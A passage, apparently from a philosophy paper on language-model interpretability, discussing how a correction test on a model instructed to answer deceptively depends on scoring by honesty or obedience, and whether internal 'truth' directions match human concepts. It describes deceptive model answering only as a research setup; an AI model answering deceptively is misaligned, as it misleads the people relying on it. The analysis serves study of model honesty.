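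A correction test on Tiwari and colleagues' model would also have to specify whether answers are scored by honesty or by obedience, because they had instructed the model to answer deceptively. Suppose the model misreads a true statement as false and, trying to deceive, calls it true. Correcting its reading should make it call the statement false, which is less honest but follows the instruction better. The test would therefore detect the misrepresentation if it scored answers by obedience, but miss it if it scored them by honesty.

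Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of language models' states may not match human concepts, because training shapes the models under pressures quite unlike those on animals. This is a difficulty for anyone who starts from human labels. A direction could track a property that people have no word for but that coincides with truth on every statement researchers have tried. The direction would then have content, as Egan's critics maintain, but "truth" would still be a gloss on it.
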